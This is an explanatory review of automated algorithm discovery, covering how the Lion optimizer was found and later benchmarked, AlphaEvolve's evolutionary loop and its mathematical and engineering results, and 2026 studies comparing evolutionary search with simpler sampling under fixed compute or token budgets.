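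Each search ran for about three days on 100 TPU v2 chips, Google's machine learning processors. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about nine in ten duplicated an earlier one, leaving 20,000 to 30,000 to evaluate at up to 20 minutes each. Each chip therefore ran a few hundred programs in sequence. Results varied so much between searches that Chen and colleagues ran five and then started another round from the best program. In total, the searches took about 3,000 TPU-days.

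High scores on these small tasks poorly predicted performance on real ones, which could be more than 10,000 times as large. Early in about half of 50 searches, programs began to do worse on larger tasks while their scores on the small ones kept rising. A broader search on the small tasks could not have replaced testing on larger ones. Chen and colleagues tested promising programs on a task ten times as large, then moved only those that beat the baseline to one 100 times as large.

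The program that came through still contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and other clutter. Software removed the lines that had no effect, and the researchers then removed others that made no difference to quality, merged two steps into one and rewrote three lines as a single sign function. The result was Lion. If w is a weight, g its current gradient and m a running average of past gradients, each step is

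w ← w − η × (sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here η is the learning rate and λ controls how strongly the rule shrinks the weights. The sign function keeps only the direction of the change, so every weight moves by the same amount, apart from the shrinking term. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. The human-designed signSGD had already used the sign function in 2018, but Lion combines it with a different way of averaging gradients.

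### How Lion has fared since

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion brought large gains on images, including reaching the same accuracy with up to five times less compute when training on one very large collection. Training with Lion was also up to twice as fast on two smaller collections of text. On their largest text collection, models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with the existing optimizer, though they did slightly better on other language tasks. Google has used Lion in its system for predicting clicks on search ads.

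Other researchers have mostly tested Lion on language models. *No Train No Gain* (2023) reports that training sometimes broke down when Lion simply replaced AdamW in existing code. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) notes that published comparisons disagree and suggests that the inventors of an optimizer may tune it better than they tune competing optimizers because they know it well.

Tuning does seem to explain much of the disagreement. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed, a gain as large as many claimed for new optimizers. They then carefully tuned each of 11 optimizers. Lion performed about as well as AdamW, sometimes slightly better and at worst 5% slower, but its disadvantage grew with model size.

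Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models and reached a similar conclusion. Lion beat AdamW on a 124-million-parameter model when trained with large batches and a long warm-up, but it scaled poorly to 720 million parameters. *PowerStep* (2026) reports results more favourable to Lion at a larger size. On models including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, Lion came close to AdamW at the low learning rate its inventors recommend, but became unstable at higher rates.

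*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) is the most positive, crediting both Lion and the human-designed Muon with a consistent speedup over AdamW. The two large benchmarks don't support that for Lion. Wen and colleagues did find a speedup for Muon and other optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix, but it fell from up to 1.4 times on small models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls Muon the first serious challenger to AdamW, although Lion is older. It lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon.

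On language models, 3,000 TPU-days of search produced an optimizer that was about as good as the one it started from but needed less memory. This may be partly because the search space favoured rules similar to those in common use and lacked the functions needed for more advanced methods. The search may therefore have been unable to find some of the matrix-based optimizers, however long it ran.

### Learning rules found since Lion

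*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later search that also produced an optimizer with sign-based updates, which beat Adam on image tasks. The candidates were combinations of components from modern optimizers, so it is less surprising that the result resembles a known one.

*OPTScientist* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing a search space. Searches over unrestricted code produce many invalid or fragile programs, while narrow spaces mostly yield variants of known methods. Its system searches a specialised programming language that rules out malformed optimizers but still allows Muon-like operations. This gives the space a larger share of workable candidates without limiting it to close variants of AdamW.

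Evolving programs is harder in reinforcement learning because each evaluation usually needs a simulated environment. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) leaves the approach out of its experiments partly for that reason. It also notes that a GPU can easily run many copies of one program at once, but not many programs with different structures.

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network as the learning rule instead of evolved code. Many agents train with the same rule in parallel, and the system uses their experience to improve it. This tests one candidate in many places, whereas AutoML-Zero tested many candidates. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives the compute for two versions, shown here with the earlier searches.

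| Search | Processors | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero, one run | 10,000 CPU cores | 5 days | 50,000 core-days |
| Lion, all searches | 100 TPU v2 chips per search | 3 days per search | about 3,000 chip-days |
| Disco57 | 1,024 TPU v3 cores | 64 hours | about 2,700 core-days |
| Disco103 | 2,048 TPU v3 cores | 60 hours | about 5,100 core-days |

The processors differ too much to compare the totals directly. Disco103 used nearly twice as much compute as Disco57 over about the same time. It was no better on Atari games, which Disco57 was trained on, but it did better on every other main benchmark. Its training also included two more families of environments, so the improvement may be due as much to a broader evaluator as to the extra processors.

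The largest reported search for a learning rule, which produced VeLO, shows the risk of relying on compute. VeLO is an optimizer that is itself a neural network, and training it took 4,000 TPU-months, about ten times the compute used for GPT-3. *Celo2*, by Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, reports that VeLO still failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. They obtained a strong general-purpose optimizer with a tiny fraction of that compute by simplifying the network's design and changing how they trained it.

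## What AlphaEvolve gains from more samples and more workers

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write changes to programs, whereas AutoML-Zero mutated them at random. It typically needs thousands of candidates, compared with a trillion in one AutoML-Zero run. Extra workers produce results sooner but increase the total number of model calls.

### The loop

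Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that needs two things from its user. One is a working program, which can be very simple, with the parts that may change marked. The other is an evaluator, which can return several scores for each program. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
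2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied.
3. A language model writes a change to the parent, usually as replacements for particular lines.
4. The evaluator scores the new program, starting with small tests so that bad programs drop out early.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

A database that favored only the highest scorers would soon fill with near-copies of one program. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts programs by traits such as length and keeps the best of each type, while island models split the population into groups that evolve mostly separately. In the 2025 version, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied most of the suggestions, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones.

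Many of these steps can run at the same time, but improvements still build on one another. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. The system took 15 mutations to evolve the program that searches for such methods.

Extra machines can finish a chain like this sooner by speeding up each evaluation. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve needs so few samples that a single evaluation can use about 100 hours of computing. Fifteen of those in sequence would take about two months on one machine. If each evaluation could be split evenly across 100 machines, the chain would take 15 hours plus the time for the model calls. The number of candidates and the total compute would stay the same, but the time saved would make longer chains practical.

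### Programs that search

A call to a language model takes far longer than testing a typical mathematical candidate, such as an arrangement of points. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) at first asked AlphaEvolve to propose a mathematical function directly. Each call produced only one function, so the calls were the bottleneck. To get more out of each call, they had the evaluator also score thousands of simple variations on the proposed function. This worked poorly, partly because they had chosen the variations in advance.

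In search mode, AlphaEvolve also writes the search procedure. The evaluator gives each evolved program the best construction found so far and a fixed time to improve it, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds. The program's score is the score of the best construction it finds. One model call can therefore lead to millions of trials without further calls. A thousand programs running for 1,000 seconds each would use about 280 hours of processor time and could test billions of candidates.

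Search mode is also sequential, because each program starts from the best result of its predecessors. Programs that make large, exploratory changes tend to do well early, while those that fine-tune a nearly finished construction do well later. The final result often comes from several specialised programs used one after another.

Trying many search methods can make up for slower hardware. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve choose as many points as possible from a three-dimensional grid with no five on the same sphere or plane. An earlier AI-assisted search, designed to run on GPUs, had found 27 points in a 10×10×10 grid. AlphaEvolve found 28 using much slower ordinary processors. The team thinks it succeeded because it explored thousands of unusual search methods until one happened to suit the problem.

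### Fewer samples from stronger models

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, also paired a language model with an evaluator to evolve programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, introduced FunSearch. Google DeepMind (2023) described its results as the first discoveries on open problems in the mathematical sciences using language models. Novikov and colleagues compare how the two systems are typically used.

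| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Model samples | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | the strongest available, with a clear benefit |
| Code it can change | one function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Information in the prompt | earlier solutions | earlier solutions, scores, background and feedback |
| Time for one evaluation | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many accelerators at once |

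This suggests that better proposals can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but compute may fall by much less. A million FunSearch evaluations of 20 minutes each would take about 330,000 processor-hours, while a thousand AlphaEvolve evaluations of 100 hours each would take 100,000, possibly on more powerful chips. At those upper limits, a thousandfold reduction in samples cuts evaluation time only about threefold. Each sample from a stronger model also takes more compute to generate.

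The table doesn't isolate the effect of the model either, because the prompts and the amount of editable code changed too. Larger models didn't help FunSearch, perhaps because their knowledge was of little use for writing a 20-line function from a sparse prompt. Novikov and colleagues tested these factors separately on matrix multiplication, with three runs per setting. AlphaEvolve did worse with a single small model, without background in the prompt, or when it could change only one function. So the stronger model was only one of several things that reduced the need for samples.

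### From two threads to twenty

Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of parallel threads on a single problem. A thread here is a worker that makes its own model calls and tests the resulting programs, while sharing its best constructions with the others. The problem concerns functions f that are never negative and are zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Combining f with itself gives a new function,

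(f ∗ f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx

and the aim is to make its highest point as low as possible relative to the square of the area under f. The best published value was 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve eventually reached 1.5032. The team used this problem for its tests because a candidate takes little time to score.

The averages cover 100 runs with 2 threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10, and 10 with 20. The results were noisy, but runs with 20 threads consistently beat the published value much sooner than runs with 2. The 20-thread runs also made more model calls in total before beating it.

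This puts an upper bound on the speedup. Twenty threads make calls about ten times as fast as two, so a tenfold speedup would have left the total number of calls unchanged. The total was higher, so the speedup must have been less than tenfold. A fivefold speedup, for example, would have doubled the number of calls, and would correspond to a value of about 0.7 for λ, the exponent that forecasters use for research workforces.

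Part of the loss presumably comes from choosing new programs before the results for others are in, a disadvantage that Kandasamy and colleagues analysed. Georgiev and colleagues recommend using many threads to explore quickly, and fewer threads over a longer period to keep costs down.

Someone with 20 threads could instead run ten separate two-thread searches and stop as soon as one succeeds. The experiment used 200 threads in total at every setting, but the team reported the average run, not the fastest in each group, so it doesn't show whether one large search beats several small ones. In AutoML-Zero's shorter test, several small ones would probably have done better. Twenty threads is also a small number, so the result is weak evidence about searches with hundreds or thousands of workers.

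### Cheap models and expensive ones

A comparison of two language models used the same problem. The expensive model cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. Over 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still the least expensive way to beat the published value, at a total of a few dollars in model fees. On this problem, extra samples were a good substitute for a better model.

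That calculation leaves out the evaluator, which has to score twice as many programs when the model is cheap. Suppose a cheap call costs one unit, an expensive call costs 30, and scoring a program costs E. For every expensive call, the cheap model needs two, so the comparison is

2 × (1 + E) against 30 + E

The cheap model costs less overall as long as E is below 28. If it needed ten times as many calls rather than twice as many, E would have to be below about 2.2. A cheap model is therefore most useful when scoring is also cheap. If every candidate requires a long training run, a laboratory would probably do better to pay for a model that makes good proposals.

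Georgiev and colleagues say that the gap in the number of calls tends to grow on harder problems. On one of these, the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate constructions. The problem was to make Nikodym sets as small as possible, using a recipe that works in many different spaces. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite space such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set.

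AlphaEvolve runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally called a cheaper one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a weaker model produces worse ideas on average but adds variety. If so, mixing models partly addresses Trammell's worry about copies that share their mistakes.

### What it found on 67 problems

Novikov and colleagues first tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues extended the list to 67 problems and also published their failures. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most, so one team could cover far more problems than it could have studied one by one. The table gives a few examples.

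| Problem | Best earlier result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most points on a 64×64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Most spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes (side length) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s with "discrepancy" 2 | 1,160 | 380 |
| Exponent relating a set's differences to its sums (higher is better) | 1.2715 | about 1.21 |

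Other researchers had suspected that 112 points would fit on the 64×64 grid but hadn't found an arrangement in months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after the team described the symmetry they expected.

Some results kept improving with longer runs. For a problem related to the one in the thread experiment, the best known value was 0.8892, and the theoretical maximum is 1. A quick run raised it to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 using gradient methods, so Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer. After a few hours it also began using gradient methods, and after several more it reached 0.961. The quick run's gain over 0.8892 was about a tenth of the longer run's.

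AlphaEvolve raised a bound on sums and differences of whole numbers from 1.1446 to 1.1479, and then to 1.1584 in a longer run. Mathematicians later reached 1.1731 with a different approach, closer to the methods behind the original bound. They started from a published result that AlphaEvolve had improved, so the comparison isn't quite fair to AlphaEvolve, but it does show that 1.1584 was not the limit for the problem.

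The team looked for counterexamples to several conjectures and found none, but those conjectures may be true, in which case no number of samples would have helped. The last two rows of the table do show a weakness in the search, because better constructions were already known.

Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve works best when a problem has a smooth score that it can improve in small steps, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise. One example is their search for seven identical, infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another. They based the score on the distances between the cylinders, because counting the touching pairs would have scored a near miss no better than a wide one. AlphaEvolve found an almost exact solution in two hours. A smooth score rewards partial progress, and such rewards also gave evolution its advantage over random search in AutoML-Zero.

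They concluded in 2025 that AlphaEvolve was good at finding the right combination of standard ideas when no one had yet taken the time to look, but probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new insight. *The Novelty Bottleneck* draws a similar distinction between tuning and new ideas. The line isn't sharp, though, because a new combination of known methods can also be a useful discovery.

### Gains inside AI development

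AlphaEvolve has also improved the software and chips used to build AI systems. The first three figures below come from Google DeepMind's original announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and the last two from its update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| Use | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers | recovers 0.7% of worldwide computing capacity |
| Matrix multiplication in Gemini's training | 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% |
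| FlashAttention, a GPU routine used in language models | up to 32.5% faster |
| One of the largest transformer models at the payments company Klarna | training speed doubled |
| Schrödinger's models of the forces between atoms | training and use about four times as fast |

The data center gain comes from a very short formula. When a job needs a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

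−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the scheduler favors the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula prefers machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. This avoids leaving processors idle on a machine that has run out of memory. AlphaEvolve developed the formula from the one Google already used, testing candidates in a simulator based on past workloads. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year.

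For Gemini, AlphaEvolve changed how a large matrix multiplication is divided into smaller pieces. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so the 1% saving in training time implies that this routine took up only about 5% of training. Even if further search reduced the routine's time to zero, training would be only about 5% shorter than before AlphaEvolve's change. The saving in engineers' time may matter more. According to the announcement, days of automated experiments replaced weeks of expert work, while Novikov and colleagues put the earlier effort at several months.

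The evidence for chip design is harder to assess. In 2025, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's TPU chips. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process also found this improvement, so the finished chip may have gained nothing. The 2026 update says that Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in designing its next TPUs and has built one of AlphaEvolve's circuits into them, but gives no figure for the benefit. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing cache, a chip's fast temporary storage, while similar work had previously taken people months.

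The company chose which successes to publish, and the announcements don't give the number of samples behind each. The gains at Klarna and Schrödinger are much larger than those in Gemini's training, perhaps because Google's engineers had already optimised their own code heavily. Doubling the speed of a whole training process also differs from speeding up one routine within it.

Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, used AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data. They ran ten controllers with ten evaluators each, using 100 TPU chips in total. Within 24 hours, or at most 2,400 chip-hours, AlphaEvolve made three operations 2.5, 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast as expert-written code. Much of the largest gain came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats, which nearly halved the running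 time at that stage. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with fewer chips, so it isn't clear how many of the 100 the search needed. A programmer still reviews the best program before adding it to the library, because no one has found a reliable way to check automatically that the new code is equivalent to the old.

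## Whether evolving earlier programs beats sampling afresh

Building on earlier programs takes longer than sampling fresh ones in parallel, so it has to give better results to justify the extra time. Several groups compared the two approaches in 2026 under equal budgets. Letting the model revise a working program usually helped, but the large archives that systems like AlphaEvolve keep often didn't help enough to justify keeping them.

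The groups compared the methods at equal budgets but measured those budgets differently, which can change which method does better. A request that includes five earlier programs counts as one model call, but it may use several times as many tokens as a request for a fresh program. Counting calls therefore favours searches with long prompts, while counting tokens or dollars takes the extra input into account.

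### Nine bounds at $20 each

Besides restating the uncertainty inequality, Gideoni and colleagues tested three search methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had $20 per problem to spend on Gemini 2.5 models:

- Independent sampling asks for a new program every time and keeps the best.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs at a time. After the first batch, each prompt includes three programs from the previous batch with their scores. The method picks these at random from the programs that ran without errors, so it doesn't favour high scorers. After ten batches it starts again from nothing.
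- ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, keeps an archive and chooses parents by both score and diversity. It produced 500 to 800 programs per problem, one per generation.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
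| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances among 16 points (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere, 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 |
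| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Across nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. The sequential method beat ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and lost on three. It also beat independent sampling on four problems and did worse on two. The sequential method chose its examples at random, so its gains over independent sampling came from showing the model programs that worked, without selecting the best ones.

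Running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, so ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each, and luck could have decided some of the individual results. The difference in waiting time is clearer, with the simple methods taking one to three hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve about ten, because its work is harder to spread across processors.

Independent sampling probably does well here because each program can run for five minutes and do its own numerical search. A new program can get close to the best known answer without building on earlier ones. The sphere problem is an exception. Models tend to build an arrangement from scratch in their first answer, and none of the three methods came near the 592 spheres that mathematicians had already reached by other means.

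First drafts are much less useful when programs are hard to get right. On ten Kaggle contests, with 24 hours and one GPU for each, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two, while the sequential method did so on six. Programs written in one go almost never ran, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a debugging step to both simple methods. They also used the methods to design agent scaffolds, but noisy scores made it hard to tell which design was best.

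### Many edits of the best program

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tested an even simpler way to build on earlier programs. The method keeps only the best program so far. In each round, the model writes N separate edits of that program, and a computer runs and scores them all. The best edit replaces the current program if it scores at least as high. N is the breadth of the search, and the number of rounds is its depth.

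One experiment compared rounds of 64 edits with rounds of 512. The version with 512 edits per round ran for an eighth as many rounds, so both made the same total number of edits.

| Problem | Rounds of 64 | Rounds of 512 | Total edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 200 | 25 | 12,800 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 600 | 75 | 38,400 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | 80 | 10 | 5,120 |

On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores, and the best result came from rounds of 512 edits. Rounds of 512 also did best on the Erdős problem, alone or combined with a method that adjusts the model's weights. On the set problem, the methods did not differ significantly, but Beck and colleagues limited the competing methods there to ones that work in large batches, so that result provides little evidence about rounds of 64. Three runs per method are too few to detect small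 differences, but cutting the number of successive rounds to an eighth did not visibly worsen the results. A laboratory able to run 512 edits at once could therefore finish in about an eighth of the time with the same compute.

Some depth was still useful. Beck and colleagues also tried repeated sampling, which makes the same number of edits but always starts from the original program. It did worse on circle packing. On the Erdős problem its average was high, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best run.

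The best circle packing took 14 rounds and under five hours on eight GPUs. It improved on the previous published record by less than a hundred-millionth, which suggests that the leading methods have all reached nearly the same limit. For the Erdős problem, the best score came in round 70 of a 12-hour run, after about seven times the comparison's edit limit. Better results on that problem evidently required more total search, even though the search could be broad.

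On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues also tested many features of more elaborate systems, including keeping several top programs, adding random or dissimilar ones, evolving 64 separate groups, and showing the model each program's output. None gave a significant advantage, and most lowered the score. One reason may be that editing weaker programs leaves fewer edits for the best one.

### What a tested program costs in tokens

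Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, gave each search 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, worth about $4, on each of 40 problems from ALE-Bench. This budget covered everything the model read and wrote. The problems come from past programming contests and have no known best answer. One example is planning a patrol route for a camera car. The searches could test their programs on five public cases, and hidden cases determined the final score.

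For each search, they calculated the token price of a tested program:

token price = tokens spent ÷ programs tested

The token count includes calls that don't produce a program, such as those that write notes or check whether an idea is new. A search can therefore use many tokens per tested program because its prompts are long, because it makes many extra calls, or because many of its programs are never tested.

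The table gives the average score over the 40 problems. The token prices follow from the number of programs tested.

| Search | Programs tested | Token price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, a fresh program each time | 96 | 6,300 | 1,426 |
| Independent attempts of six turns | 54 | 11,100 | 1,560 |
| AIDE | 47 | 12,800 | 1,429 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 14,600 | 1,542 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 16,700 | 1,458 |
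| ShinkaEvolve port | 27 | 22,200 | 1,402 |

In each six-turn attempt, the model writes a program from the problem statement, then revises it five times using the test results. The next attempt starts again from the statement. The budget allowed about nine attempts per problem. They beat best-of-N by 133 points, even though best-of-N tested nearly twice as many programs. They also beat the version of ShinkaEvolve that Xu and colleagues adapted to their test, by 158 points.

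The port used many tokens per program tested, mainly because earlier programs from its archive filled almost half of each prompt. A fifth of its requests for changes also produced nothing it could test. But this token use doesn't explain the whole gap. In an earlier set of runs, Xu and colleagues gave the port twice as many tokens as their own method, FlashEvolve. The port tested 47 programs to FlashEvolve's 39 but still scored 108 points lower.

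FlashEvolve starts most of its later attempts from the best program so far, with no clear benefit. It scored 18 points below the independent attempts, a difference well within the noise. In a more direct test with five runs of each version, starting from the best program added 41 points, also within the noise. Most of the gain over best-of-N therefore seems to come from revising a program a few times, and little from passing programs between attempts.

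Nine attempts of six turns could all run at once, so the user would wait for six turns instead of the 36 in the long chain. The short attempts also scored about 100 points higher than the chain in this test. But with 50 public cases instead of five, no version that revised programs was reliably better than another.

Detailed test results helped the model repair programs. When a program passed only some cases, the model fixed it completely on the next turn 52% of the time with detailed results, but 36% of the time when it was given only the total score and the number of cases passed. Final scores were 13 to 42 points lower with less feedback, but those differences weren't statistically reliable.

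The advantage over fresh sampling varies with the task and the model. On ten contests held after the model's training data ended, best-of-N scored 75.2% and the six-turn attempts scored 73.2%. With GPT-5.2 on the original 40 problems, the six-turn attempts led by 78 points. With Gemini 3 Flash, all the searches finished within 42 points of one another.

ShinkaEvolve did worse in the earlier ALE-Bench test by Gideoni and colleagues. On ten of the problems, each method could write 50 programs, so ShinkaEvolve's long prompts did not put it at a disadvantage. Both simple methods still beat it on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that it lost because it changed parts of files instead of rewriting them, or because it committed early to a poor approach.

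### Thirty harnesses and no universal winner

The largest comparison is *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), by Gupta, Lei and colleagues. They started with Hill Sampling's basic procedure, which always edits the best program so far, and added the parts of two more elaborate systems one at a time. One of these systems was OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. They tested 30 harnesses with four models on three mathematical problems, using 3.1 million model calls.

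Every harness called a given model the same number of times on a given problem, from 160 calls for the largest model to 1,600 for the two smallest. Gupta and colleagues ran each harness five times and compared its best result with the best of five baseline runs. Because one lucky run can easily decide such a comparison, they also ran the baseline 30 or 100 times for each combination of model and problem, then drew random groups of five from those runs to see how much the best result varied.

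The strongest harness usually edited the best program but picked a random earlier one 20% of the time. It beat the baseline on at least seven of the 12 pairings in 91% of the random draws. That result would be statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the 30 harnesses tested. The full OpenEvolve design beat the baseline on at least seven pairings in only 3% of the draws, the lowest figure of all, even though the budget counted only calls and so didn't penalize its longer prompts.

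No single change helped everywhere. Choosing among several top programs, instead of always editing the best one, brought no significant gain on any pairing. Making fewer edits per round and running more rounds helped some models on some problems and hurt others. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) covers the same choice between breadth and depth with a fixed number of calls. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, the best split there also depends on the task and the model's capability.

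The ranking can also change with the total budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks, varying the number of separate runs and the number of steps in each. On one task, the method that looked worst with one run was the best with 40. On another, the best number of steps was well below the usual setting, so extra runs would have been a better use of the budget.

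Such a reversal can happen because the expected best score depends on the spread of a method's scores as well as their mean. Suppose one method's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and another's have a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. The first is better on average in a single run. The best of 40 runs is, on average, about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 60.8 for the first method and 66.6 for the second. A comparison based on one run of each would usually favor the first method, even though the second is the better choice for someone who can do 40 runs.

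Gupta and colleagues propose starting runs with several harnesses and dropping the weak ones, rather than choosing one harness in advance. A run's score at the halfway point predicted its final rank well on almost every pairing. Their best schedule starts 12 runs with various harnesses, then keeps five after a quarter of the run, two after half and one after three quarters. This uses as many calls as (12 + 5 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 5 full runs.

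In simulations based on the completed runs, this schedule averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five full runs of the baseline and 84.54% for five full runs with randomly chosen harnesses. With 12 machines, it would take no longer than one ordinary run. But nearly two thirds of the total improvement over the baseline came from one small model on one problem, and another small model did better on that problem with five ordinary runs than with this schedule.

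These results apply to fairly small searches. The variety that an archive preserves may matter more after thousands of steps than after 40 or 100. The ShinkaEvolve port gained another 54 points when Xu and colleagues doubled its tokens, so it hadn't reached its limit. They also point out that they used their own adaptations of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, and the original developers might have got better results.

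### What the later steps contribute

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined the programs from 121 evolutionary runs on mathematical and programming problems. The runs used four systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, and had 100 steps each. The line of descent from the starting program to the final best one typically had only six steps on the mathematical problems and four on the programming problems, so most of the 100 steps went into branches that contributed nothing to the final best program.

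The runs were therefore much longer than their chains of useful edits. In principle, a search that tries many edits in parallel each round could make six successive improvements in far less time. It might need more than six rounds, because it's impossible to tell beforehand which edits will lead to further improvements, but it wouldn't necessarily need 100.

On mathematical problems, ordinary tuning could often replace the later steps. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from partway through the runs and had a language model identify the adjustable numbers in each, typically about six. A standard tuning method then tried 24 combinations of values. This improved 22 of the 36 programs tested. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the final best program from the same run, 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, a run had reached 0.521 after 100 steps, and tuning one of its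 intermediate programs raised the score to 0.886.

Tuning needs only one model call and 24 evaluations, so it takes far less compute than continuing the evolution. It doesn't replace the early steps, which have to produce a program worth tuning. Changing numbers, as tuning does, was also the systems' most common type of edit, although edits that changed the structure of the algorithm or made it more efficient were more likely to raise the score.

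About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five steps before. Some of these may be routine lines that many programs need, but the share of repeated lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had led to a new best program and sent each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again. The new programs typically reached 76% of the original's score, so much of the gain came from the prompt and the rest from chance. Sampling several programs from each prompt would give the search more chances to find a good one.

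### Frequent and rare improvements

In AutoML-Zero, keeping partial solutions was essential because a fresh random program almost never worked. A language model's first draft is usually far better than a random program, so starting again wastes less. Revising that draft may add little when it already contains a good numerical search, as in many of the mathematical problems. But a few rounds of feedback can help more than many new drafts when the first one has bugs or handles only some cases, as in the Kaggle and ALE-Bench tests.

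How often a change improves the current program also affects which method works best. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FML-bench* on 18 machine learning research tasks, such as making a model more robust or protecting the privacy of its training data. Six agents used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same tools. Each agent could run 100 experiments per task, and they repeated every test three times. The score is the improvement over the starting method as a fraction of the metric's full range.

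| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | explores a tree of solutions in stages | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | edits the best version and keeps only improvements | 0.192 |
| AIDE | improves the best solution and repairs failed ones | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | evolves several populations | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 | develops separate ideas that share nothing | 0.132 |
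| AIRA | balances promising and little-tried branches of a tree | 0.132 |

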